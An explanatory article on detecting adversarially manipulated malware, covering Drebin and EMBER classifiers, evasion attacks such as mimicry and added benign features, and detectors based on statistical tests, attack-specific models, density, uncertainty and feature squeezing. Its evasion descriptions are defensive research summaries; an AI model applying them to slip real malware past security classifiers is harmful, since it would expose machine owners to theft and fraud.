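# Detecting adversarially manipulated malware instead of classifying it correctly

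## Evasion of malware classifiers and what it means to flag a sample

Malware is software that does harm on the machine that runs it, for instance by stealing data or sending text messages to premium numbers at the owner's expense. Antivirus products traditionally recognised it by signatures, which are patterns that analysts extract from a captured sample and store in a database. Signatures can only catch malware that somebody has already captured, and *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (Park and Yener, 2020) gives this weakness as a reason for the turn to machine learning. A learned model infers patterns from many labelled files and can then classify a file that nobody has analysed. A model that labels files malicious or benign is called a malware classifier, or in many papers a "malware detector".

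Malware authors can exploit the patterns a classifier has learned by changing parts of a malicious file that its harmful function does not need, until the classifier labels the file benign. The altered file is called an adversarial malware sample, and the attempt to get it past the classifier is called an evasion attack. Some defences try to make the classifier itself harder to fool. Others leave it unchanged and add a manipulation detector, which scores how likely it is that someone altered the file to evade the classifier (papers often call this the "adversary detector"). This second approach relies on the hope that an altered file is easier to recognise as altered than as malicious.

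### From a file to a score

A classifier works on numbers, so the first step is to compute a list of them, called features, from the file. Static features come from reading the file without running it. Dynamic features come from running it in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and recording which system functions the program calls, which files it edits, and what it sends over the network. Static analysis uses fewer resources, but it misses code that a program downloads or decrypts only once it is running.

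The best-known static system for Android is Drebin. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) designed it to run on the phone itself, where monitoring apps as they run would use too many resources. Drebin extracts eight sets of strings from each app. Four come from the manifest, where every app declares the permissions, hardware and components it uses, and four come from the app's code, including sensitive function calls and network addresses. The apps in the collection contained roughly 545,000 different strings. Drebin represents each app as a list with one position per string, which holds a 1 if the app contains the string and a 0 if it does not. An app that sends premium text messages has a 1 for the permission to send messages and probably another for telephony hardware.

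The model is a linear support vector machine, which learns one weight per feature, positive if the feature indicates malware and negative if it indicates benign software. An app's score is the sum of the weights of its features, and the app counts as malicious if the score exceeds a threshold. On 123,453 apps and 5,560 malware samples, the model detected 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1% and beat nine of the ten antivirus scanners it was compared with.

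A Windows program file has a header that describes it, sections that hold its code and data, and sometimes an overlay, which is extra data after the last section (*Against All Odds*, 2020). The standard feature set for classifying these files comes from *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018). Five of its eight feature groups require parsing the file's structure, for example to read the header's timestamp and target machine. The other three treat the file as plain bytes. They count how often each of the 256 byte values occurs, make a similar table that also accounts for local randomness (entropy), and collect statistics on readable strings. The classifier is a model of boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees whose outputs add up to one score. This setup remains in use as a benchmark, and *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) uses a classifier trained on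 the 2018 data.

In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) updated the feature set to 2,568 numbers, 88 of which record errors and warnings from parsing the file. They added these because malicious files that someone has packed or modified after compilation often do not parse cleanly, so the classifier's input already holds some traces of tampering. Their tree model caught 94.48% of malware at a 1% false positive rate on files from the twelve weeks after its training data ended. They also assembled 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. On these the model's precision-recall score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.57, against 0.997 on the ordinary test set. Part of that fall comes from the far smaller share of malware in the second test, which lowers this measure by itself, and nobody established that whoever made these files was trying to evade a machine-learning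 model. Still, the ordinary test score is a poor guide to how well the model detects files that slip past other defences.

### How added content moves the score

A linear model scores an app with a weighted sum of its features, so each added feature with a negative weight lowers the score. An attacker can add enough of these features to bring a malicious app below the detection threshold without changing its harmful code.

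*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2017) explains that an attacker trying to evade Drebin can generally add features safely, since an extra permission or code that never runs does not disturb what the app already does. Removing features is riskier, because the app may need them and Android closes an app if a careless edit has left its code inconsistent. In a simulation that reduced Drebin to its 10,000 most informative features, an attacker who knew the weights needed only two changes per app to bring detection down to 60%, at a 1% false positive rate. Two changes were enough because some weights were large, up to about 2.5 in absolute value, so a single feature could change the score substantially. Capping the weights reduced the largest to 0.5, and the attacker then needed fifteen changes for the same effect.

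Changes that aren't designed to fool the model lower detection much less. The same group ran malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles Android code to hinder reverse engineering, and detection never fell below 90%.

An attacker who does not know the classifier's weights can still attempt mimicry, which means copying the features of benign software. The attacker needs only a collection of benign and malicious apps and knowledge of which features the classifier uses, and then adds features that are common in benign apps and uncommon in malware. Mimicry was less efficient per change in the experiments, but after many changes the altered malware had nearly the same feature distribution as benign apps. Demontis and colleagues conclude that no learning method could then separate the two with satisfactory accuracy, and that the weakness lies in the choice of features. A manipulation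 detector that reads only those features must have the same limitation.

Boosted trees have no single weight per feature, and the effect of changing one feature depends on the file's other feature values. Attackers can still exploit them in a similar way, because any content added to a Windows file changes its byte counts and string statistics, even if the program never uses that content.

### Feature space and problem space

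The experiments above changed lists of numbers, but malware authors have to change files. Researchers usually call the set of all possible lists feature space and the set of real programs problem space. Feature extraction converts a file into a list, but converting a list back into a file is not simple, because many different files can produce the same list and some lists match no working file.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, made this precise. Suppose a malicious file has feature list x and the attacker has computed a change δ that would make x + δ benign. Altering the real file to match usually produces x + δ + η, where η stands for side-effect features, the ones that come along because the program must still work. A new function call, for example, needs valid parameters and the libraries it depends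 on. The attacker cannot compute η in advance in most cases, and it may push the score either way. A realistic attack also has to respect four constraints:

- the alterations the attacker is able to make automatically,
- the program's function, which must survive,
- plausibility to a human analyst who inspects the file,
- robustness to preprocessing, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

Some manipulated malware is easy to flag. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that one earlier attack on Android classifiers left artefacts that simple checks can find without machine learning, and that another added permissions the app never used, which a tool could detect and discard. Their own attack, designed to avoid such traces, inserts working slices of code from benign apps into the malicious one. In tests on data from 170,000 apps, it evaded both Drebin and a version of Drebin with capped weights,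 taking minutes per app.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real file can exist only if an attack on the feature list exists. A classifier with no weakness in feature space is therefore safe in problem space too, provided the feature-space test allowed every change that a real file could undergo. An attack that succeeds in feature space may still fail in problem space, because the side effects of building the real file can spoil it. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues on these grounds that only attacks on real files represent the actual threat. For Android, the gap between feature-space and real attacks may be modest in practice. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) reports that in preliminary experiments, side-effect features did not notably weaken attacks on a refined version of Drebin's feature set.

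### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its learned parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit files and see the model's outputs. Grey-box covers the range in between, and Park and Yener warn that researchers have to define the term exactly in each study. Few malware authors will ever have the vendor's parameters, but researchers still use white-box tests because a defence should not depend on secrecy, and because secrecy gives limited protection, since adversarial malware made against one model often evades another.

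Once a manipulation detector is in place, whether an attack accounts for the detector matters more than how much the attacker knows about the classifier. An oblivious attack targets only the classifier, while an adaptive attack tries to evade both. An oblivious attacker may know every weight in the classifier and still be caught by the detector, so a good result against oblivious attacks doesn't show that the detector would stop adaptive ones.

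The main alternative to a separate detector is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on manipulated malware with the correct label. Li and colleagues write it as a problem with two nested steps:

minimise over θ the average of [ F(θ, x, y) + β · max F(θ, x′, 1) ]

Here θ is the classifier's parameters, and F measures its error on a file with features x and true label y. The inner maximum is the highest error over altered versions x′ of a malware sample (the label 1 means malicious), and the outer step adjusts θ to reduce that error. β sets the weight of robustness relative to ordinary accuracy. Finding the worst x′ is computationally intractable when features are binary, so developers use whatever their attack algorithms find. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained against one set of attacks remained vulnerable to attacks outside that set.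 Detectors have a related problem, since most must also learn from examples of manipulation or assumptions about what it looks like.

### The combined decision rule

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, and Li and colleagues state the same rule for combining the outputs of two models into one verdict. The classifier f labels a file malicious or benign. The detector g returns a number and flags the file if that number exceeds a threshold τ. Either label can occur with or without a flag, which gives four cases.

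| Classifier f | Detector g | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| malicious | no flag | malicious |
| malicious | flag | malicious |
| benign | no flag | benign |
| benign | flag | depends on the mode |

In the first three rows, the verdict is the one the classifier would have given on its own. For the fourth, the system has two options. In conservative mode, it treats the file as malicious. In deferred mode, it gives no verdict and passes the file to a sandbox or a human analyst for further analysis. The two modes lead to different mistakes, and the defender has to decide which are more acceptable.

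As the table shows, a file is accepted only if f classifies it as benign and g does not flag it. Adding a detector can therefore remove files from the accepted set but never add any, so it cannot increase the number of manipulated samples accepted from a fixed collection. The drawback is that it can also flag benign files that look unusual. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, for instance, set τ so that 5% of validation files had detector scores above it.

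The table also shows that the adaptive attacker needs a working malicious file that f classifies as benign and g scores at or below τ. The value of the arrangement depends on whether such a file exists and how hard it is to find.

A flag is weaker evidence of manipulation than the word "adversarial" suggests. The detector has only the submitted file, with no earlier version to compare it with. Its score measures how far the file departs from a model of normal software, or how closely it resembles manipulated samples from training. Honest developers also produce unusual files, and DexGuard is designed to let them alter their own programs. Conservative mode blocks a flagged file, whereas deferred mode only marks it for further examination.

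### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a linear classifier of the Drebin type labels an app benign if its score is 0 or less, and a malicious app scores 3.0. If the attacker adds a feature with a weight of -3.5, the score drops to -0.5 and the classifier labels the app benign.

The defender then adds a rarity detector, because an attacker has reason to use a feature with a strongly negative weight even if hardly any benign app has it. The detector finds the app's negative-weight feature that is rarest in benign software and subtracts that feature's frequency from 1 to get a score. With τ at 0.99, it flags any app that contains a negative-weight feature found in fewer than 1% of benign apps. The feature of weight -3.5 occurs in 0.2% of benign apps, so the detector gives the app a score of 0.998 and flags it.

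An attacker who knows about the detector avoids rare features and adds three common ones, with weights of -1.5, -1.0 and -1.0. The rarest of the three occurs in 15% of benign apps. The classifier's score is again -0.5, and the detector's score is 0.85.

| Version of the app | Classifier score | Detector score | Conservative mode | Deferred mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 3.0 | 0.60 | malicious | malicious |
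| one rare feature added | -0.5 | 0.998 | malicious | further analysis |
| three common features added | -0.5 | 0.85 | benign | benign |

With the detector in place, evasion takes three changes instead of one. Changing two of the common features is not enough, since 3.0 - 1.5 - 1.0 leaves 0.5, which is still malicious. The results of an evaluation therefore depend on how the evaluator attacks the defence. The detector always stops the oblivious attacker, who changes the feature with the largest effect. It also stops an adaptive attacker with a perturbation budget of two features (the most the attacker may change), but fails completely at a budget of three.

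The defender could lower τ, but that would flag more benign software. Even the current rule would probably flag a great many benign apps, because Drebin's features include component names and network addresses that each appear in only a handful of apps.

The value of forcing an attacker to make three changes instead of one depends on how much effort the changes take, and the number of altered features is a poor guide to that. Pierazzi and colleagues found that limiting this number is less relevant for attacks on real files, where one slice of borrowed code can add many features at once. Adding three common features may therefore take hardly more effort than adding one rare one. But the borrowed code also adds side-effect features that the attacker did not choose, and any of these could be the rare one that sets off the detector.

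## Statistical tests and detectors trained on known attacks

The rarity detector in the worked example depends on a guess about which features an attacker will choose. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) looked instead for a property that every manipulated sample must have because it fools the model. This was one of the earliest attempts to flag manipulated inputs rather than classify them correctly, and they tested it on Drebin's Android apps, images and medical data.

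### The argument that manipulated samples must differ

A distribution describes how often each combination of feature values occurs in a population of files. A classifier learns an approximation of the malware distribution from a finite number of training samples. An adversarial malware sample is still malware, so it belongs to the real population. Grosse and colleagues argue that it cannot also follow the learned distribution, because the classifier would then have labelled it correctly. Manipulated malware must therefore have its own distribution, and a statistical test will detect the difference given enough samples.

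Manipulated malware may differ statistically from the malware a classifier was trained on, but this difference does not help a defender decide which of the files labelled benign have been manipulated, because ordinary benign apps also differ from the training malware. The defender needs a difference between manipulated malware and benign software, which the first difference does not guarantee. The attacker chooses the feature distribution of the manipulated malware and can use mimicry to bring it close to that of benign apps. If the two distributions matched exactly, no test on those features could separate the two groups, however many files the defender collected.

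When some difference remains, the argument doesn't establish how many files are needed to detect it. Grosse and colleagues study this experimentally, and they acknowledge that they could only test attack algorithms that existed at the time.

### How the two-sample test works

A two-sample test compares two sets of feature lists, here a set X from n training files and a set Y from m suspicious files. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. The test measures the distance between the two sets and calculates how often chance alone would produce a distance at least that large.

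The measure Grosse and colleagues chose is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(X, Y) = max over f in F of [ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ f(yⱼ) ]

Each f is a function that turns a feature list into a number, and F is the set of functions allowed. The MMD is the largest gap that any of them can produce between the average over X and the average over Y. Nobody has to search through the functions one by one. If a kernel k defines F, where k is a measure of how similar two files are, the squared MMD comes down to three averages, for which Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, give the exact estimator:

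MMD² ≈ average k within X + average k within Y − 2 · (average k between X and Y)

Grosse and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²). It equals 1 for identical files and falls towards 0 as they differ more, with σ controlling how quickly. For lists of zeros and ones, ‖x − y‖² is the number of features in which two apps differ. As an invented example, if the average similarity is 0.60 within X, 0.62 within Y and 0.58 between them, the squared MMD is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.06.

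The test uses resampling, also called bootstrapping, to estimate how often chance alone would produce an MMD of at least 0.06. It pools the two sets, draws two new sets from the pool at random, and computes the MMD again. Grosse and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these random splits whose MMD is at least as large as the original one. If 12 of the 10,000 reach 0.06, the p-value is 0.0012, which is below their threshold of 0.05, so the test rejects the null hypothesis.

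### Results on Android apps

For the malware experiments, Grosse and colleagues cut Drebin's feature set to 955 features and trained a neural network that reached about 97.7% accuracy. They then ran several attacks on the feature lists. Two of these, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and an attack on linear support vector machines, change features by fractional amounts. A feature that records whether an app requests a permission must be 0 or 1, so, as they concede, a simple check would catch these samples without a statistical test.

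The other two attacks are more informative. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) repeatedly changes whichever feature would most alter the model's output. The fourth attack targets decision trees and changes the features on which the branches split. Both altered about two features per app, and for both the test needed 50 manipulated samples to reject the null hypothesis in all 200 repetitions. On unaltered data, the test accepted the null hypothesis about 95% of the time, as it should at a threshold of 0.05.

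Fifty apps with two changes each were enough for the test, which is a little surprising. A plausible reason is that JSMA tends to pick the same influential features, so the altered apps share features that ordinary apps rarely have in common. An attacker who spread the changes over several common features would be much harder to detect, but nobody tried this against the test.

The attacks also gave the attacker unrealistic freedom. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), the group's earlier Drebin study, let an attack add at most 20 features, all in the manifest. In 2017 the group dropped that restriction to simulate a stronger adversary, and did not consider whether the altered apps would still work.

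The group also ran the test separately for each class. The test again needed 50 samples to detect JSMA in every arrangement. It needed between 10 and 50 to detect the decision-tree attack in three arrangements, and failed to detect it in the fourth even with 500. A defender could group suspicious files only by the label the classifier gave them, since their true class is in doubt. The paper's table and text contradict each other on whether grouping by that label or by true class worked better.

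### Results on images

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the test needed 10 samples to detect the attack on support vector machines, 50 for FGSM and 100 for JSMA. It failed to detect the decision-tree attack with 500 samples, which is unsurprising because that attack changed one pixel on average.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, then repeated the test with a stronger attack of their own that was not designed to evade it. The test did not reject the null hypothesis with 100 digits, or with all 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification.

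Gao and colleagues reproduced the test's failure to detect manipulated images and traced it to how earlier researchers had used the test. Those researchers had used a Gaussian kernel, which weighs all differences between images evenly, so the test needed many samples to detect a difference concentrated in a few places. They also hadn't tuned σ to make the test more sensitive. When Gao and colleagues switched to a kernel that compares images through the inner layers of a trained classifier, and tuned it, the test detected the manipulated images. The distributions had therefore differed all along, but the earlier test was too weak to show it. Gao and colleagues worked only with images, so it is unknown whether the same holds for malware and stronger attacks.

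### Why a batch cannot condemn one file

Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the batch as a whole does not look like the reference data. The test does not identify which files are responsible, and a single file is too little to estimate a distribution from. Grosse and colleagues call this the main limitation of the method and presented the test as a way to study manipulated samples more than as a defence.

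The figure of 50 also assumes that every file in the batch is manipulated. If only a share ε is manipulated and the rest resembles the reference data, the MMD shrinks to ε times its value for a fully manipulated batch, and the number of files needed grows roughly as 1/ε². If one file in ten is manipulated, the test needs about 5,000 files instead of 50. In experiments by Grosse and colleagues, the test likewise lost confidence as they mixed in more legitimate inputs. An attacker who submits a few files among thousands of legitimate ones gets this protection without extra effort.

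Batches can also differ from the reference data without any attack. On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues measured an MMD of 0.105 for unaltered digits, 0.14 for JSMA samples and 0.306 for mirrored digits. The measure responds to any change, including concept drift, the gradual shift in software over time.

Dependence between samples can also cause false alarms. The usual resampling procedure assumes independent samples, and Gao and colleagues showed that it rejects the null hypothesis far too often when samples are dependent, for instance when an attacker makes many variants of one original. Malware has this problem too, since it commonly arrives in families of near-copies. Gao and colleagues corrected for dependence with a different resampling method. They propose using their test to check whether a collected dataset contains only natural data, and a verdict on the whole batch is enough for that.

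### An extra output for manipulated samples

To judge single files, Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier an extra output for manipulated samples, so an Android model labels each file benign, malicious or manipulated. They first train an ordinary model and generate manipulated samples against it. They then train a new model in which all of those samples carry the third label, whereas adversarial training would label them malicious. Manipulated samples make up a third of each training batch.

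The defence cost little on clean data, where accuracy on Drebin fell by 0.2 percentage points. Against attacks aimed at the new model, it did not help much. JSMA had fooled the original network in 99.991% of cases by changing 2.3 features on average. After the retraining, Grosse and colleagues saw no increase in robustness, but the attack now had to change 5.8 features. That is a rise of about 150%, yet still fewer than six changes in an app, and far below the 20 that the 2016 study had allowed. (The detection rates above 80% that they report come from the other datasets.)

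They also tried a cruder version of JSMA, which at first needed 6.6 changes to evade the network. After they trained the network on samples from this version, the same attack failed even with 90 changes. A defender who tested only with the crude attack would have thought the problem was solved.

The network did much better against samples that the attacker had computed on a separate model trained on the same data. When that model was an ordinary network, the defended network assigned 98.6% of the samples to the third label and misclassified 0.8%. When the attacker's model also had the third label, the defended network assigned only 47.1% to it and misclassified 35.8%. This second attack required knowing the type of defence but no access to the defended network.

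In a footnote, the group acknowledges that later work by Carlini and Wagner had shown the approach to be vulnerable to optimisation-based attacks, which need more computation. Such an attack searches over many steps for the smallest change that makes the model give the label the attacker wants. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the extra class succeeded every time on images. Researchers who test Android defences have since called the design DNN+.

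### One detector per attack

Later malware researchers also trained on manipulated samples but divided the work among several models. In *Combination of General-Purpose and Attack-Specific Detectors against Adversarial Malware*, Namura, Kimura and Cheng (2025) argue that attacks differ so much that one model trained on all of them learns each one less well. In their system, a general classifier examines every file first and passes those it labels benign to several second-stage detectors, each trained on manipulated malware from a single attack generator. If any of these detectors labels the file malicious, the system treats it as malicious, which is conservative mode with several detectors instead of one. The detectors learn to label files malicious or benign, so they are really narrow second classifiers.

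The researchers tested this on 51,709 benign and 14,275 malicious Android apps, each represented by 10,000 yes-or-no features. They generated manipulated samples with FGSM, JSMA, mimicry and pointwise. Pointwise takes a sample that has already been manipulated and removes changes at random to make the alteration as small as possible.

According to the published counts, the reported accuracy figures for the four attacks cover only manipulated malware, so the table gives the percentage of it that each system caught. AT-rFGSM is a network adversarially trained on a variant of FGSM, and ADE-MA is a group of five networks adversarially trained on four gradient-based generators.

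| System | FGSM | JSMA | Mimicry | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network alone | 2.84 | 24.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AT-rFGSM alone | 99.05 | 42.57 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ADE-MA alone | 99.37 | 47.36 | 38.04 | 36.60 |
| Ordinary network plus four attack-specific detectors | 99.19 | 98.25 | 99.37 | 97.90 |

The improvement is very large, and it added few false positives. By the published counts, the second stage raised the number of benign apps wrongly labelled malicious from 62 to 97, out of roughly 10,340. But each detector was tested on samples from the same generator that produced its training data. The manipulated samples were also made before the second stage existed, so none of them can have been designed to evade it. The bottom row therefore measures how well the system recognises four oblivious attacks that its detectors were trained on.

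### Attacks missing from the training data

Namura and colleagues tested only four generators. They did not report how a detector trained on one, such as FGSM, performs against another, such as mimicry, though they had everything they needed to make that comparison for all four. The nearest evidence is in the middle rows of the table, and it is indirect because those systems are adversarially trained classifiers, not second-stage detectors. AT-rFGSM caught nearly all FGSM samples but almost no mimicry or pointwise samples, about as few as the network with no defence. ADE-MA, which was trained on more kinds of attack, transferred better but still missed more than half of the samples from each of the other three generators. The attack-specific detectors learn in much the same way, from manipulated malware labelled malicious, and there is no obvious reason why they should generalise better.

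Grosse and colleagues directly tested whether an extra output class trained on one attack can detect another. They used only the MNIST digits. Trained on JSMA, the model flagged between 77% and 99.6% of FGSM samples, with higher rates for larger changes. Trained on FGSM, it flagged 9.6% of JSMA samples and misclassified the other 90%. FGSM alters the whole input at once and JSMA only a few features, so perhaps a detector trained on subtle changes also detects crude ones, but not the reverse. The test covered only this pair of attacks, and the group did not run it on Drebin.

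There is little wider evidence on malware because few researchers look for it. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) notes that earlier evaluations of adversarial training for malware used the same attacks to produce training and test samples. In the exception he cites, such training helped in some cases but did not consistently protect against varied attacks. He also points out that generated samples tend to cluster near the classifier's decision boundary because the generator stops once the label flips. An attacker who continues past that point, or inserts whole slices of benign code as Pierazzi and colleagues did, may produce files unlike anything in the detector's training data.

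Namura and colleagues count dozens of known evasion attacks and concede that building a detector for each is not realistic. False alarms would also add up, since a benign file has to pass every detector. Their four detectors together wrongly blocked about 0.34% of benign apps, in addition to those the first stage had blocked. Forty detectors that made mistakes at the same rate, on different files, would block about 3.4%, and an attacker could still evade them with a new method.

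## Scores taken from the classifier: density, uncertainty and response to small changes

Detectors trained on known attacks need examples of manipulation and tend to miss attacks that the examples leave out. Another family of detectors instead examines how the classifier processes a file. A defender can inspect the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes on the way to a label, and can also run the network on the same file several times under slightly different conditions. Defenders hope that the results will look unusual whenever someone has manipulated the file, whatever method they used.

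Researchers designed most of these detectors for images and only later tried them on malware. They rely on the structure of a neural network, which consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the activations in the previous layer. The first layer takes the features as input, and the last gives the probability of each label. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and the network computes its label directly from the last hidden layer.

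### Kernel density

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) assumes that real data lie roughly on a surface, called a manifold, that occupies only a small part of the space of possible inputs. On this view, an attacker who changes an image without changing what it shows must push it off the manifold. The manipulated image then gets the wrong label but does not lie among the genuine images with that label.

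Their first score measures how close an input x is to the training samples of the class that the network assigned to it:

density(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The sum runs over the training samples xᵢ of that class, and φ(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer. The kernel is the Gaussian function that Grosse and colleagues used in their two-sample test, but here it scores one input at a time. If a malware classifier labels an app benign, the density is low when few benign training apps produced similar activations, and the detector flags the app if the density falls below a threshold. Feinman and colleagues reported performance over all possible thresholds, so a defender would have to choose one, for instance from the scores of known clean files.

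The bandwidth σ also needs tuning. If it is too small, the density is close to zero everywhere except very near the training samples. If it is too large, the density varies little from point to point. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found the best value to be 3.79 for handwritten digits and 0.26 for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

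Density cannot detect a manipulated sample that lies very close to genuine samples of the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues acknowledged this and added a second score for such cases.

### Bayesian uncertainty

The second score uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Normally developers stop doing this once training ends. Feinman and colleagues left it on, ran each input through the network 50 times, and measured how much the output varied. For a single output ŷ the uncertainty is

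U = average of ŷ² − (average of ŷ)²

Suppose half the runs give a malware probability of 0.2 and half give 0.8. The uncertainty U is then 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. If every run gives 0.01, U is 0. The detector flags inputs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that the network is unsure about manipulated inputs.

Feinman and colleagues combined density and uncertainty into one score with a logistic regression, a simple model that weights the two. They measured its performance as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen manipulated input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 50% is guesswork. The AUC was 92.6% on digits and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. They trained the regression on manipulated samples from the same four attacks they later tested, so their description of the method as oblivious to the attack algorithm applies only to the two scores.

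One comparison directly relevant to malware used two versions of an iterative attack. The first stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image, and the second continued for a fixed number of steps well beyond that point. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was higher than for the original image in 83.4% of samples from the first version, but in only 4.0% of those from the second. The density score was lower than for the original image in 76.4% and 98.8% of samples respectively.

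Ma and colleagues later trained an uncertainty detector on a simple attack and tested it on the version of that attack that went further. The AUC was 2.65%, so the detector almost always rated the manipulated image as less suspicious than the genuine one. A sample far inside the wrong class keeps its label even when half the network's units are switched off, so the output hardly varies. Uncertainty therefore detects manipulated images from attackers who stop early, and density detected the others only because these images were still far from the genuine ones. Carlini and Wagner later defeated both scores with attacks that took the scores into account.

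### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues proposed a measure of how the data around a sample are spread out. If the points near x lie along a line, doubling the distance from x roughly doubles the number of neighbours. If they fill a plane, it multiplies the number by four. The local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, is the exponent in this relationship, and Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁ to rₖ between x and its k nearest neighbours:

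LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]

If three neighbours were at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the estimated dimension would be about 1.4. If they were at 3.2, 3.6 and 4, it would be about 9.1, because neighbours at nearly equal distances are typical of a space with many dimensions.

The detector computes this number at every layer of the network by comparing the activations for x with those for a batch of 100 normal training samples. A logistic regression then combines the estimates into one score. It is trained to separate manipulated samples from normal and randomly altered ones, so this method also needs examples of attacks.

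The assumption behind LID is that an attacker who can alter every coordinate of an input will do so, which moves the sample off the low-dimensional surface of real data into the much higher-dimensional space around it. The evidence on images looked good. LID outperformed density and uncertainty for all five attacks on all three image collections. When Ma and colleagues trained it only on the simplest attack and tested it on four others, the AUC was between 82% and 93%.

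Ma and colleagues also attacked their own detector with an optimisation that tried to lower the LID score while changing the label. The attack failed on all the digits and on more than 95% of the other images, even when the detector used only one layer. But it targeted the score at that layer only, while the full detector uses every layer, so the test of the full detector was not fully adaptive. They presented the work as a proof of concept and had not tuned the attacks to be as strong as possible.

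Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, soon found weaknesses in LID that did not require an adaptive attacker. They varied how confidently the attack made the network misclassify, and they also tested images that had been manipulated to fool a different network. LID was ineffective against these transferred images. A malware author without access to a vendor's classifier would probably also build a substitute and attack that.

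### Dense-layer analysis

In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) trained a second neural network to decide whether an input is manipulated from the pattern of activations it produces in the classifier's dense layers, where every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The second network's output is the score, so the patterns it flags depend on what it learned in training.

The assumption is that fooling a network leaves a recognisable pattern in these layers, and that the pattern is similar for different attacks. Ma and colleagues' results offer some support, since on CIFAR-10 the LID scores of manipulated images could be told apart from those of normal images only from the dense layers onwards. Sperl and colleagues reported that the detector worked on images, language and audio, and that it generalises from one set of manipulated samples to others.

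They did not test the design on malware. It would be easy to apply there, because networks that take Drebin's features as input commonly have only dense layers. But the second network would still have to be trained on example attacks, and close mimicry would defeat it, as it would any detector that uses only the classifier's features.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi introduced the simplest of these methods in *Feature Squeezing* (2017). They observed that inputs often contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that an attacker can exploit the excess. Their detector makes a simplified copy of the input, runs both versions through the classifier and compares the resulting probabilities. For images, they reduced the number of colours, which removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothed the picture, which removes large changes to a few.

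The score is the L1 distance between the network's probabilities for the original input and those for the simplified copy, which is the sum of their absolute differences. For example, if a network gives an image probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and gives the simplified copy 0.2 and 0.8, the distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The detector flags the image if the distance exceeds a fixed threshold. The method assumes that simplification removes the attacker's changes but keeps the features that matter for a genuine input.

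Xu and colleagues reported an accuracy of 99.74% on a test set in which half the examples were manipulated, but they claimed this only for oblivious attacks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) described attacks that produce images with the same label before and after squeezing, which keeps the distance below the threshold. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that running existing attacks at greater strength was enough to evade detection.

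### Why yes/no features are different

Feature squeezing has the most obvious problem with Drebin's features. Reducing precision does nothing to a feature that is already either 0 or 1. Smoothing replaces a pixel with something like the average of its neighbours, which makes sense because nearby pixels usually belong to the same object, but neighbouring positions in a list of permissions and function names aren't related in this way. A defender could try another simplification, such as dropping rare features, but would have to show that benign apps keep their labels afterwards.

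The assumption behind LID fits poorly too. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but typically changes only a few features of an Android app, mostly by adding some. This may not increase the dimension of the sample's surroundings. The formula also relies on distances that vary continuously, but the squared distance between two lists of zeros and ones is always a whole number. The detector partly avoids this problem by measuring distances between activations, which vary continuously.

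The idea of a manifold has a deeper problem, which is that a malicious app doesn't have to resemble other malicious apps. An attacker who manipulates a picture of a cat has to keep it looking like a cat to a person. A malicious app only has to do its harm, and the feature list may not record which part of the app is harmful. An app can therefore lie in the middle of the region of benign software, with high density and low uncertainty, and still be malicious.

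### Uncertainty in Android classifiers

Two years before the PAD study, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) tested whether a defender could use an Android malware classifier's labels when its confidence is high and set them aside when it is low. Their paper, *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, examines a form of deferred mode that uses the classifier's own uncertainty to detect manipulation.

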